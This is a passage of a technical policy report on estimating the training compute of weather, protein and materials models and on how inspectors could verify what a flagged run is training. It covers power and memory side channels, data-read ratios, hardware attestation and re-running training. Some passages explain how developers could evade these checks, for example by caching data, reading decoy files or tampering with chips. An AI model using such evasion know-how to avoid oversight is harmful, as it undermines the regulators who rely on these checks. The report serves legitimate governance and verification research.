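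6ND somewhat overestimates the compute for AERIS, even with the correct number of tokens. The version with 40 billion weights processed 50 images per second at 10.21 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or about 2.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per image, while 6ND gives 2.5 × 10¹⁷. The estimate is probably too high because some weights act once per image rather than at every grid point.

Materials models such as UMA have the same problem as GraphCast, since the compute needed for a training example depends on the number of atoms and on how many neighbours each atom has. In the versions that obtain forces by differentiating the energy, the loss already contains a derivative that the backward pass has to differentiate through, so the factor of 6 is likely to be too low. For these models, a compiler's count or a log of chip-hours is probably a much better starting point than the formula.

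### How large the known runs are

The table below puts several scientific runs on one scale. Some of the figures are estimates or ceilings worked out as above.

| Model | What is known about the run | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 32 TPU v4s, about 4 weeks | 1.1 × 10²¹ | Estimate by Subramanian and colleagues |
| Largest model in the 2026 weather scaling study | 64 A100s, 3.3 days | 2.25 × 10²¹ | Published |
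| FourCastNet | 3,072 GPUs, 67.4 minutes | Below 4 × 10²¹ | Hardware ceiling |
| AERIS, 1.3 billion weights | 3 million images | About 2 × 10²² | 6ND, with grid points as tokens |
| ESM-2, 15 billion weights | 1 trillion tokens | 9 × 10²² | 6ND |
| Two protein models from 2021 | 480 V100s, about 3 weeks | Below 1.1 × 10²³ together | Hardware ceiling |
| xTrimoPGLM | 768 A100s, about 163 days | 6 × 10²³ | 6ND; Epoch AI agrees |

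In a later survey of 1,196 biology models, most of them released since September 2024, Epoch AI found reported training compute between 10¹⁷ and 10²⁴ FLOP. A run at the top of that range costs millions of dollars, and the largest biology-specific runs use about a hundredth of the compute of frontier training runs. Most developers don't give enough information for an estimate, and Epoch AI knows little about what drug companies train in-house, so larger runs may have gone unreported.

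Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences with 40 billion weights, is one of the largest in the survey. The 6ND formula gives 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP for each trillion tokens it trains on, so it would pass 10²⁴ FLOP after a little over 4 trillion tokens.

The weather models in the table are all below the European threshold of 10²³ FLOP, and the larger protein models are close to it or above it. Most of the models are far enough from any legal threshold that a twofold or even an eightfold error wouldn't matter. An inspector could clear GraphCast from its chips and dates alone, because even at their peak rate the chips would have performed only 2 × 10²² FLOP. But an overestimate like the one that is easy to make for xTrimoPGLM would wrongly put ESM-2 above 10²³.

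### AERIS and the meaning of a throughput record

AERIS is the best evidence that scientific laboratories have machines capable of much larger runs. Hatanpää and colleagues ran the 40-billion-weight version on 10,080 of Aurora's nodes, each with six GPUs, and sustained 10.21 exaFLOPS (10.21 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second). That figure covers the whole training loop, including data loading and synchronisation between chips.

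Oak Ridge National Laboratory has done something similar at a lower rate. *ORBIT-2* (Wang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 1.8 exaFLOPS on 32,768 GPUs for a model that turns coarse climate data into detailed maps. The largest version has 10 billion weights.

If someone kept either system running at those rates, it would reach the usual thresholds in these times:

| Training compute | At the AERIS rate | At the ORBIT-2 rate |
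|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 2.7 hours | 15 hours |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 27 hours | 6.4 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 11 days | 64 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 113 days | 1.8 years |

These times are for hypothetical runs. Developers can set a throughput record by running a training program long enough to measure its speed, then stopping long before the model has learned anything useful. An inspector watching the AERIS test would see real training on more than 60,000 GPUs but couldn't infer the size of a finished model from it.

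Hatanpää and colleagues evaluate forecasts only from the smallest AERIS model, which has 1.3 billion weights. They don't state its training compute, but training on 3 million images of about a million grid points each would take roughly 2 × 10²² FLOP by the 6ND formula. That is about half an hour at the record rate, although the small model can't run that efficiently on the machine.

For the 40-billion-weight version, they only project that training on 3 million images would take about 15 hours, which would need around 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about as much as xTrimoPGLM. They were also trying to train a version with 13 billion weights, which they expected to take about a week on an exascale machine, or 1.5 million node-hours. At the speed they measured for that version, that is about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If they finish this run, it will be several times larger than any weather or protein run in the table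 above.

They describe the 13-billion-weight run as a practical challenge because of the computing time it needs. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP at the record rate would take about 27 million node-hours, 18 times as much as the 13-billion-weight run. Aurora is a shared machine, and it's hard to imagine its other users giving it up for almost four months to train one weather model.

### Will scientific runs reach frontier scale?

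Computing power may not be the main constraint, however. The weather scaling study by Subramanian and colleagues is the most direct evidence on whether a much larger run would be worth doing. They chose several compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁶ and 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. For each budget, they trained models of different sizes to find the one with the lowest error, giving smaller models more data so that every model used the same compute. The best size grew roughly as the budget to the power 0.58, and the error fell predictably as the budget increased.

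They then extrapolated the trend to 3 × 10²⁰ and 2.25 × 10²¹ FLOP, which gave model sizes of 379 million and 1.23 billion weights, and trained two models of nearly those sizes. Both stopped improving before they reached the predicted error. By then the smaller model had gone through the training data about 6 times and the larger one about 14 times, and the larger one did noticeably better on weather it had seen than on weather it hadn't. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that a shortage of data is the most likely cause. Stronger regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising its examples, narrowed the gap but didn't bring the error down to the prediction.

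There is only one historical record of the weather, so frontier-scale training on ERA5 would look odd. A laboratory that spent 10²⁶ FLOP with the same patches and the same 14 passes through the data would need a model with about 56 trillion weights, by 6ND. Treating every grid point as a token would reduce that to 3.5 trillion, which is still more than 40 times the size of the largest AERIS configuration.

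Forecasters also may not need larger models. In the study, a model with 204 million weights matched GraphCast's accuracy with less than a tenth of its compute. Kiefer, Balaprakash and Wang (2026) followed up the study in *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data* by testing forecasts of up to ten days. They found that error averaged over all weather variables could appear to improve neatly with scale while forecasts for many individual variables got worse at long range.

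Still, this evidence covers one dataset at one resolution, with models that make a single forecast. Subramanian and colleagues say that diffusion models may scale differently, and AERIS did learn from about 50 passes through its data. Higher resolution could also use a lot of compute. ORBIT-2 is designed to produce global maps at 0.9 km, which have about a thousand times as many points as the ERA5 grid. The study is a reason to doubt that weather models will reach 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP soon, but a rule-writer shouldn't treat it as a guarantee.

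Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the largest protein language models has grown 3.7-fold a year since about May 2021, with an interval of 2.0 to 6.0. Its earlier estimate of 8- to 10-fold a year covered biological sequence models more broadly over the six years to early 2024, so it includes a period of faster growth. The newer estimate is based on 18 models, the four largest at each point in time. The rate is 4.0 if only the largest model at each point is counted and 2.7 if the ten largest are. The interval for the ten largest is 0.7 to 8.3, which doesn't rule out a decline.

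Starting from 10²⁴ FLOP, growth of 3.7-fold a year would take these models past 10²⁵ in just under two years and past 10²⁶ in three and a half. With the growth rates at the ends of the interval, reaching 10²⁶ would take between 2.6 and 6.6 years. But growth may already have slowed. If training compute had grown 3.7-fold a year from xTrimoPGLM's 6 × 10²³ FLOP in mid-2023, the largest biological model would have used more than 10²⁵ FLOP by early 2026. The largest that Epoch AI found used around 10²⁴. This comparison is only suggestive, because xTrimoPGLM may have been unusually large for its time and many developers don't report their compute.

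Data is probably part of the explanation. Epoch AI thinks progress in biological AI depends more on the amount and quality of data than on compute. Its earlier report estimated the total stock of known protein sequences at about 7 billion, or 1.4 trillion tokens. Kiefer and colleagues describe a common rule for language models of using about 20 tokens per weight. By that rule, one pass through every known protein would suit a model with 70 billion weights and take 6 × 10²³ FLOP, the amount used to train xTrimoPGLM. The rule may not hold for proteins, but it gives a sense of scale.

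Under the same rule, weights and tokens grow together, so if compute grew 3.7-fold a year, training data would have to almost double every year. Between 2022 and 2023, the protein databases that Epoch AI tracked grew by at most 20%, and GenBank, a DNA database, grew by 31%. Developers can repeat their data or generate more of it. ESMC's 6.2 trillion training tokens are already well above Epoch AI's estimate of the whole stock. But the returns may be modest. Chen and colleagues found that performance on protein tasks tended to rise by a constant amount each time compute was multiplied by the same factor, and that on 12% of tasks more training seemed to make the model worse.

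Training data for materials science may have more room to grow, because it comes largely from quantum-mechanical calculations. A laboratory with a large supercomputer can run more of these, although each one takes a lot of computation.

New government machines would ease the limit on compute much more than the limit on data. A system running ten times as fast as the AERIS test would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 11 days, but it wouldn't lengthen the weather record. The US Genesis Mission, launched by President Trump's executive order in November 2025, aims to train scientific foundation models on the federal government's research data. It could ease both limits if that data is usable, and a national programme could justify giving one project far more machine time than a research group normally gets.

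The easiest way to use frontier-scale compute for science is probably to train on text as well. Epoch AI notes that a language model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP typically learns from around 10 trillion tokens, so its developer could include every known protein sequence and biological data would still be a small minority of the training data. A scientific laboratory that did this would have a model that writes ordinary language, which an exemption for narrow scientific models would be unlikely to cover.

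The gap in training compute between models trained purely on scientific data and frontier models may well widen. Epoch AI's earlier report estimated that training compute for frontier models grew roughly 5-fold a year, faster than its later estimate for protein language models. But most legal thresholds are fixed numbers, so a protein model could use a hundredth of the compute of the largest language models of its day and still pass 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years.

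## What power, memory and network signals reveal about a scientific run

An inspector who has estimated a run's training compute still doesn't know what the model is learning. The signals that flagged the run might also show this. Several teams have built accurate detectors from such signals, but they tested them almost entirely on language and vision models. Most claims about the signals of a scientific run therefore have to be inferred from how developers carry out those runs.

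### What the detector studies tested

Rahman and Tajdari took readings once a second from nine counters that Nvidia GPUs already keep. The counters measure how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data passing in and out over PCIe, the link between a GPU and the rest of its server. They computed 166 statistics from each short window of readings. They then used a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, to determine whether the workload was AI and, if so, whether it was training or inference.

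The classifier was right 98.2% of the time across 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. That figure and the error rates in the earlier example of a thousand jobs cover nearly all the runs, including many that Rahman and Tajdari deliberately disguised. For honest workloads alone, they kept every run of one workload out of the classifier's training data, then tested it on that workload, and average accuracy was 97.6%. This number is more useful here because a weather model would also be new to the classifier.

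Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured electric current by clamping a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200. Each recording lasted five seconds, with ten million readings a second. Their 930 recordings of undisguised workloads cover seventeen language and code models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen, compared with 55% for labelling everything as training.

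The clearest sign of training in these recordings was the weight update. The optimiser does little arithmetic and mostly moves data to and from memory, so the current drops briefly and its frequencies shift. Most weather models would show the same drop, because their developers use the same kind of optimiser, but it might be harder to see. The update takes time in proportion to the number of weights, while the forward and backward passes take time in proportion to weights multiplied by tokens. In the largest run of the weather scaling study, each GPU handled about 16,200 patches of the map per update, compared with 4,096 tokens for most of the models that Gargiulo and Kulp fine-tuned. Other things being equal, the update would take up about a quarter as much of each step. Large language-model runs can also process many tokens per update, so a short drop wouldn't identify a weather model.

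A power meter for a whole building picks up a simpler signal, a regular rise and fall in power use. This happens in large-scale training because thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results together at each step. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated this signal and designed a tracker that follows the rhythm even when it drifts. With an honest operator and a meter that took at least two readings a second, the tracker detected at least 96% of training runs in five-minute windows, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. All of their data was simulated, so a real building might give different results. They also acknowledge that other workloads with a similar cycle would set off the tracker.

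Kimpson and colleagues assume that training cycles repeat between 0.5 and 1.5 times a second. The largest run in the weather scaling study fits that range, with one update about every 0.99 seconds, so it would look like a typical language-model run on that meter. At the speed that Hatanpää and colleagues measured for the version of AERIS with 40 billion weights, AERIS would make one update every 39 seconds. That is far too slow for the range that the tracker searches, although shorter cycles inside each step might still show up. But the difference comes from the batch size and the number of chips, and a language-model developer could choose the same values.

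None of these studies reports a result for training a weather, protein or materials model. The honest training runs that Rahman and Tajdari name are for image classifiers, GPT-2, BERT and language models of up to 70 billion weights. Gargiulo and Kulp only fine-tuned language and code models. The scientific workloads in both catalogues are non-AI computing, such as Rahman and Tajdari's simulations of particles under gravity and the Fourier transforms that both teams ran.

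More recent collections of workloads don't fill the gap. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) is a dataset of GPU power recordings from the fine-tuning and inference of language models. *Minos* (2026), which classifies workloads on scientific clusters, includes two programs that apply neural networks to science: DeePMD, which speeds up molecular simulation, and OpenFold, which predicts how proteins fold. But the training runs in its catalogue are of general models such as LLaMA2-7B.

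Because of this absence, the published accuracy figures may not hold for scientific training. They probably hold fairly well for a weather transformer, which does much the same arithmetic as a language model. They are less likely to hold for FourCastNet, which uses Fourier transforms inside the network, because a classifier that has learned to associate those transforms with non-AI work might mislabel its training. The chips could also be a problem. Google trained GraphCast on its own TPUs and AERIS ran on Intel GPUs, but Rahman and Tajdari tested only Nvidia hardware, as did Gargiulo and Kulp.

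The other consequence, which matters more for out-of-scope flags, is that these studies don't show whether scientific training can be distinguished from language-model training, because none of them tested this.

### Inferring the architecture from a trace

The closest anyone has come to that test is a public challenge from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) released recordings of 3,430 training jobs on an academic cluster and asked researchers to identify which of 26 neural networks each job was training. All the jobs were training runs, so a classifier had to find differences between architectures. The paper's best classifier, a random forest that used one minute of GPU readings from the middle of a job, was right 93.02% of the time. Accuracy on the first minute was only about 83%, possibly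 because most jobs start by loading and preparing data in similar ways.

Two of the 26 classes are scientific networks. SchNet and DimeNet predict the properties of molecules from the positions of their atoms, and are early relatives of materials models like UMA. Tang and colleagues list them simply as graph networks and give no separate scores for them. Together they account for 72 of the 3,430 jobs, or 2.1%, so a classifier could have mislabelled nearly all of them and still reached 93%. (This is approximate, because the scores count GPU recordings and one job can produce several.)

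Even a perfect score on those two classes would be limited evidence that the method would work in an inspection, because the classifier chose from a fixed list of networks and had seen examples of every one. An inspector will usually face a network that isn't on any list. Recognising a U-Net would also tell an inspector very little about its purpose, because engineers use the same architecture for medical scans, satellite pictures and image generation.

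Security researchers have extracted more detail. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) identified a transformer's family from a GPU's power and temperature, with 95% accuracy among eight language models and about 91% among eight vision models. They also estimated details such as the number of layers. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) found in exploratory tests that a GPU's radio emissions leak information about a language model even from one metre away.

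However, Chaudhuri and colleagues studied finished models, and part of their method may not carry over to training. The most distinctive pattern they found was a staircase in the power trace, which appears when a model generates a sentence word by word and each word takes slightly more work than the last. During training, a transformer normally processes all the words of a sentence at once, so the staircase should disappear. The researchers also scored language and vision models separately, so it is unclear whether their method could tell one type from the other, which is the comparison closest to the one an inspector needs to make.

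Inferring a model's architecture could help identify unusual scientific models. GraphCast's chips spent most of their time waiting for data from memory, so its power trace probably looks quite different from a transformer's. The method would be much less useful for the newer weather models that are transformers.

### Activation memory and the division of the map

Weather models differ physically from language models in some ways, starting with the size of a single example. During the forward pass, a network stores intermediate results, called activations, for use in the backward pass. Subramanian and colleagues say activations limit the size of their weather models far more than weights do.

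Their largest model, which has 1.24 billion weights in 32 layers, shows why. It represents each of the map's 64,800 patches by 1,792 numbers, and an array of these numbers for the whole map takes 232 MB in 16-bit form. If each layer stores about 17 arrays of this size, a common estimate for transformers, the activations for a single example need about 126 GB. The weights, gradients and optimiser's records need about 20 GB, assuming 16 bytes per weight. A language model with the same layers would need only about 8 GB for the activations of a 4,096-token text.

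This is hard to turn into a test. Sixteen of those texts processed together would take as much memory as the weather example, and so would one text of about 65,000 tokens. Rahman and Tajdari's counters show how much memory is in use but not what it holds. The memory needed for a weather example also depends on the patch size, which the developer chooses.

Because one example is too large for a GPU, weather modellers often cut the map into regions and give each region to a different chip. Developers of large language models more often divide the weights. Subramanian and colleagues explain that dividing the weights would have helped them little, because their problem was the size of the activations. But language-model developers also divide long texts across chips, and Hatanpää and colleagues borrowed one such technique for AERIS.

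Chips that hold neighbouring regions may also need to exchange data along the borders, as in a conventional weather simulation. In the scaling study, the model shifts its attention windows in every second layer, so part of the map must move between GPUs. This regular exchange between neighbouring chips is perhaps the most recognisable sign that a run is processing a map.

An inspector would have trouble seeing this exchange. If four GPUs each hold a quarter of the map, every shift moves about 5.5 MB from each GPU. The model has 16 shifting layers, and each shift is made and then undone in both the forward and backward passes. The total is about 0.35 GB per update, compared with about 2.5 GB for the 16-bit gradients that all the GPUs have to combine. Subramanian and colleagues also kept the exchange inside servers with four directly linked GPUs, so an inspector who monitored only the cables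 between servers would miss it. The nine counters don't measure those direct links either, although more detailed GPU monitoring tools do.

AERIS doesn't have this exchange. Hatanpää and colleagues distributed whole windows among the chips, so no chip needs a copy of its neighbour's border. Most of the remaining traffic consists of exchanges among the GPUs in a server, transfers from one group of layers to the next, and the combining of gradients, all of which language-model clusters also produce. The team, which achieved the highest throughput on a weather model, removed the border exchange only because it was inefficient, but this also removed one of the clearest physical signs of a weather model.

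### Training schedule, precision and repeated data

The length of the training steps may give a better clue. When weather modellers finish by training on longer forecasts, as Google DeepMind did with GraphCast, each update takes longer. According to Subramanian and colleagues, GraphCast's forecasts grew by one time step every 1,000 updates in this phase. The cycle in power draw would probably slow in regular stages, which would be odd in a language-model run. But this pattern would appear only towards the end, and language-model training steps also get longer late in a run, when developers switch to longer texts.

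Numerical precision can help to separate conventional simulations, which often use 64-bit arithmetic, from AI training, which mostly uses 16-bit or less. It does little to separate weather models from language models. Subramanian and colleagues and Hatanpää and colleagues both trained in 16-bit arithmetic with some 32-bit operations. The one exception is a loss function that Subramanian and colleagues tested for sharper forecasts. It converts the forecast map into waves of different lengths, using 64-bit arithmetic to avoid numerical errors. A language model has almost no use for 64-bit arithmetic, so small but steady use of it during training would suggest that the run isn't training a language model. However, Subramanian and colleagues used this loss only in the last 5% of training, and other weather models don't need it.

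Repeated passes over a small dataset might also be visible in power measurements. In the largest run of the scaling study, a new pass began about every 5.7 hours. *Comparing Power Signatures of HPC Workloads* (2023), a study of scientific programs on the Perlmutter supercomputer in California, found periodic changes in power when machine-learning programs moved from one pass to the next. It also found that conventional simulations drew more power on average than machine learning.

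Repeated passes over the same data would be weak evidence that a run is scientific. Developers may also go through a small dataset several times when they fine-tune a language model, and a well-designed data loader can start the next pass without a pause. An inspector would learn more by measuring how much data the chips read.

### Bytes read per FLOP

Weather data takes up a lot of space compared with the computation that a model does on it. The ERA5 states in the scaling study contain 71 variables on a grid of 721 by 1,440 points:

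71 × 721 × 1,440 ≈ 73.7 million values

At four bytes per value, one state takes about 295 MB. Suppose a transformer with 1 billion weights divides the map into patches of 4 by 4 points and treats each of the 64,800 patches as a token. By the 6ND formula, one training example needs

6 × 10⁹ × 64,800 ≈ 3.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP

The model needs an input state and a target state, which total 590 MB, so it performs about 0.66 million FLOP per byte read. That rises to 1.3 million if the loader can reuse one of the states or if the files store values in 16 bits. A million FLOP per byte is therefore a reasonable round number.

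With text, the same model does 6 × 10⁹ FLOP per token, and a token usually takes two to four bytes on disk. This gives 1.5 to 3 billion FLOP per byte, or a little over one billion if the program reads ordinary text and splits it into tokens itself. The weather model therefore reads at least a thousand times as much data for the same computation.

In general,

FLOP per byte ≈ 6N ÷ b

where N is the number of weights and b is the number of bytes read per token. A weather patch takes about 4,500 bytes per state, while a text token takes only a few.

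The difference would be easy to see on a real cluster. The largest run in the scaling study processed 16 examples about every second, so it must have read roughly 5 to 9 GB per second. A language model of the same size on the same 64 GPUs would have read 2 to 4 MB per second. The connection between the cluster and its storage is probably the best place to measure this. The GPUs' PCIe counters would be less reliable, because on many servers the gradients cross the same link on their way to other machines. In this run, each GPU would receive at most about 150 MB of weather data per second, and the gradient traffic would probably be several times that.

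The calculation assumes that the chips read every example from storage in uncompressed form and that the inspector can separate training data from other files, such as saved copies of the model. It also uses a fixed model size. These assumptions fail in several ordinary situations.

Video is the hardest case. An uncompressed video frame has three bytes per pixel, so a patch of 16 by 16 pixels takes 768 bytes. A model with 1 billion weights would do about 8 million FLOP per byte, much closer to the weather model than to the text model. Compressed video would raise that figure, perhaps a hundredfold. But some developers will train on lightly compressed or uncompressed frames, and the European criterion includes models that generate video from text. A large run covered by the criterion could therefore read data at a rate similar to a scientific run's.

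Caching would hide most reads of the weather data from an inspector watching the storage connection. The training set in the scaling study is about 98 TB in 32-bit form. The 64 GPUs probably sat in 16 servers, so each server would need to keep only about 6 TB on its own disks. After the first pass, the inspector would see almost no reading, and by the end of 14 passes the apparent ratio would have risen 14-fold. The AERIS dataset is only 16 TiB. Each of Aurora's servers has about 1 TB of memory, so fewer than 20 of them could hold it all.

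Larger models also perform more computation per byte. The version of AERIS with 40 billion weights performs about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per example. It reads two states of about 290 MB each for every example, which works out to 0.35 billion FLOP per byte, about the same as a text model with 120 million weights. An inspector who didn't know the size of either model could easily confuse them.

This last problem is less serious for the runs that most rules aim at. A typical language model of 10²⁵ FLOP would be trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which take up 20 to 40 TB. The run would therefore use 250 to 500 billion FLOP per byte of data, roughly a thousand times the figure for AERIS. A small text model can have a ratio similar to that of a large weather model, but it doesn't use 10²⁵ FLOP. An inspector should therefore compare a run's ratio with those of language models of similar total compute,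 not with a fixed ratio.

Even then, a low ratio would be consistent with a weather model but wouldn't prove that the run was training one, because a developer could disguise text training as weather training at little cost by having the cluster read useless files at a few gigabytes per second. A very high ratio is somewhat more informative. It suggests that the run isn't an ordinary weather run, unless the operator can show that the data was cached.

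### Protein and materials models

Protein language models have almost none of these differences. Each amino acid is written as a single letter and needs at most one byte, so a model with 1 billion weights does about 6 billion FLOP per byte read. That is slightly above the range for text, whereas weather models fall below it. A protein typically has a few hundred amino acids, so one example is about the size of a short document. The chips also don't need to divide a map among themselves or exchange data along its internal borders.

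xTrimoPGLM, which shares its training framework with a language model, would be especially hard to pick out. Even its repeated passes might leave no trace in the storage traffic, because its dataset takes up only about 200 GB at one byte per amino acid, which fits in the memory of a single large server.

The final layer might distinguish a language model from a protein model, because it scores every token in the model's vocabulary. Language models often have more than 100,000 tokens, while protein models have only a few dozen. In a small language model, this layer can take a noticeable share of each training step, and a fast current probe might detect it between the forward and backward passes. Its share shrinks as models grow, though, and is likely to be only a percent or two at 100 billion weights. Some language models also have small vocabularies because they read text letter by letter.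 Nobody seems to have tested this idea, and it would probably fail for the largest runs, which matter most to a regulator.

For each atom, a materials model like UMA needs three coordinates, a chemical element and three components of force to learn from, or about 28 bytes in 32-bit form. That is roughly ten times as much data as a text token but far less than a weather patch. Some materials models also have to differentiate through a derivative during training, which might give their steps an unusual shape. The steps might also be less regular because the number of atoms varies between examples, unless the developer groups examples to keep the work even.

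### Which differences could last

| Difference | Where else it occurs | Is it inherent to weather models? |
|---|---|---|
| Activations need more memory than weights | Long texts, large batches, video | Partly: the map is large, but developers choose the patch size |
| Chips hold different regions of the map | Long texts, high-resolution images | No: it depends on the memory of the chips |
| Neighbouring regions exchange data | Conventional simulations, some long-text methods | No: AERIS avoids it |
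| Steps lengthen as forecasts get longer | Language models that switch to longer texts | No: it is a choice of training schedule |
| Some 64-bit arithmetic | Conventional simulations | No: it comes from one optional loss function |
| Many passes over the same data | Fine-tuning, protein models | Largely, for models trained on past observations |
| Many bytes read per FLOP | Video | Largely, but caching can hide it |

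The inherent differences come from the data. A state of the atmosphere has dozens of measurements at each point on a large grid, and a better optimiser or a faster chip won't change that. The weather record also grows by only one year of data each year. Nearly everything else in the table is an engineering choice, and some of these choices are already becoming more like those made for language models. For instance, the software for the scaling study also supports dividing the weights among chips, although Subramanian and colleagues didn't need to.

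A rule based on the engineering choices would become less reliable as those choices changed. It might also penalise a weather centre for improving its software, because a more efficient run could lose the traits that identified it as scientific. The amount of data read is a better basis for a test, but it works only for weather and similar fields, and it doesn't distinguish them from video. For proteins, no physical signal in these studies realistically distinguishes a run from a language-model run of the same size.

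Researchers could check most of these predictions with little compute by training a weather transformer, a protein model and a language model of similar size on the same cluster and recording power, memory and storage traffic for each. At one update per second, a ten-minute run would give about 600 training steps. On 64 GPUs, each run would take about 11 GPU-hours, compared with the 117 that Rahman and Tajdari used for their whole dataset.

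## Evidence that can establish what is being trained

Two training runs on the same chips may differ only in their code and data, as Shavit (2023) pointed out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* To identify what a flagged run is training, an inspector therefore needs evidence about the code, the data or the model itself. Nearly all of this evidence has to come from the developer, who generally has to reveal more secrets for the inspector to learn more.

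### Declarations and cloud records

The least intrusive evidence is a form on which the developer states who is training the model, for what purpose, on which data and at what size. If the developer rents its chips, an inspector can compare the form with the cloud provider's records. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers already have most of the information needed, in billing records and basic technical data about how customers use the hardware. These records would probably show whether a job is large-scale training and how much compute it used. Providers can also check who the customer is.

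According to Heim and colleagues, nobody can currently verify the type of training data without direct access to the customer's code and data. Cloud records can catch a developer who lies about the size of a training run, but a developer who calls a language model a weather model will pass if the size is plausible for a weather model.

This method reveals very little and should work at any scale, because providers have to bill every customer. Heim and colleagues assessed its feasibility but did not run a trial. It is weaker for science than for commercial AI because weather centres and national laboratories often own their machines, so the same institution would make the declaration and keep the records. A declaration is still worth requiring, because it commits the developer to specific claims that later evidence can contradict.

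### Signed statements from secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in an isolated area that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The hardware can issue an attestation, a signed statement about which code it ran or which data it used. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes one version, in which keys stored in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software first loaded, and a temporary key signs any code or data loaded afterwards. Auditors could read these records by hand, or a developer could make a specific claim about why its workload complies, such as that the run trains only on weather data, and software could check only that claim.

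The most relevant working system is PAL\*M. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) used it to train models inside a protected virtual machine connected to one Nvidia H100. The system computes separate hashes of the code, the dataset and the finished model. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit of the file. The hardware signs the hashes, and an inspector compares them with reference values from a trusted party without seeing the data. Training datasets are often too large for protected memory, so PAL\*M can also hash each record as the training program reads it and combine the results in a way that doesn't depend on their order.

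Dataset hashes could suit weather models well, because the publisher of ERA5 could also publish reference hashes. For a private dataset, a hash proves only that the developer used a particular file, and someone the inspector trusts still has to check its contents. PAL\*M can also attest some statistics of a dataset, which might be enough to tell numbers on a grid from text.

Chantasantitam and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 124 million weights, for about seven hours, and their measurements added at most 5.6% to the time. When they fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion weights, the measurements added at most 2.3%. Each record in the GPT-2 test was a text of 1,024 tokens. A weather state takes up about 295 MB, so hashing one would take much longer, and someone would have to measure the effect on training speed.

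A large scientific run uses far more hardware than one H100. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) notes that most secure environments now available are on CPUs, where training a large model from start to finish is often impractical. AERIS ran on tens of thousands of Intel GPUs, for which PAL\*M has no tested version. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, think such mechanisms could eventually report the data used in training while protecting trade secrets, but they list tampering and the variety of chips and cluster layouts among the open problems.

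Tampering matters most for a treaty, because a government that wanted to hide a training run would have unlimited access to the chips. Chantasantitam and colleagues excluded physical attacks from their analysis, and Shavit warns that someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its attestation. Shavit proposes that inspectors examine a random sample of chips, since most such attacks leave visible damage.

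### A committed dataset with samples opened

A developer can also commit to a dataset before training. It hashes every record, combines the hashes into a single number and gives that number to the inspector. Later the inspector picks records at random, and the developer opens them and shows that they belong to the committed set. The inspector sees only those samples. If a share s of the records is not what the developer claims, the chance that k samples include at least one of them is

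1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

With 10% false records, 50 samples would reveal at least one with a probability of 99.5%.

But this only shows what is in the dataset, and the developer might have trained the model on something else. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) tries to solve this problem by having the developer hand over a transcript of the run, containing the data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training).

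The random seed for a training run can be derived from hashes of the data. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the records, so changing one bit of one record produces a completely different order. This makes it very hard for a developer to train a model first and then invent an innocent dataset that would have produced it.

They also test whether each checkpoint has briefly memorised the data that supposedly came just before it. For a record d and weights W, the score is

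M(d, W) = average loss on unseen data − loss on d

In honest runs, the average score for a stretch of data was highest at the checkpoint right after the model trained on it. Fake checkpoints that the researchers made by blending two others lacked this peak. Testing 1% of the data was enough, and Choi and colleagues estimated that this took 1.3% of the original training compute.

Their experiments used only language models, GPT-2 and the Pythia models, with up to 1 billion weights. They warn that the test may need changes for models that go through a small dataset many times, as weather and protein models do. The peak was still there in GPT-2 after a second pass over the same data, but the result could be quite different after 14 or 50 passes.

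The larger weakness is undeclared data. A developer could commit to ERA5 and train on it, but also train on text. The inspector couldn't detect the text with the memorisation test without knowing which text to test for.

### Re-running stretches of training

An inspector can check for undeclared data by repeating part of the training. The inspector starts from one checkpoint, trains on the declared data in the declared order, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If undeclared text also influenced the weights, the two should differ.

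Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original. It also wouldn't give exactly the same model, because chips add numbers in slightly different orders, causing rounding differences that stay small over a short stretch but grow over time. To check the checkpoints themselves, Shavit's proposal would also have each chip log a hash of the weights in its memory at random moments. The developer would have to produce a transcript that leads to those weights.

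Choi and colleagues showed that re-running training can detect fairly small additions to the training data. They added 5% GitHub code to the data for one stretch of training of a model that was learning from web pages. The re-run of that stretch ended measurably further from the saved checkpoint than honest re-runs did.

In the broadest test so far, *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) re-ran training on ten types of GPU for two language models, an image classifier and an image generator. They compared gradients instead of final weights and used honest runs to set the permitted difference. Fewer than 0.5% of honest stretches of training failed. When they changed one token in each input to Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, the gradients differed by about 700 times the permitted amount. Training on text while claiming to train on weather data would be a far bigger change.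 They estimate that re-running a random 5% of a long fine-tuning run would add 14.3% to its cost. However, most of the Qwen3-4B tests trained only about 25 million weights, and nobody has shown that the method works for a full scientific run that trains tens of billions.

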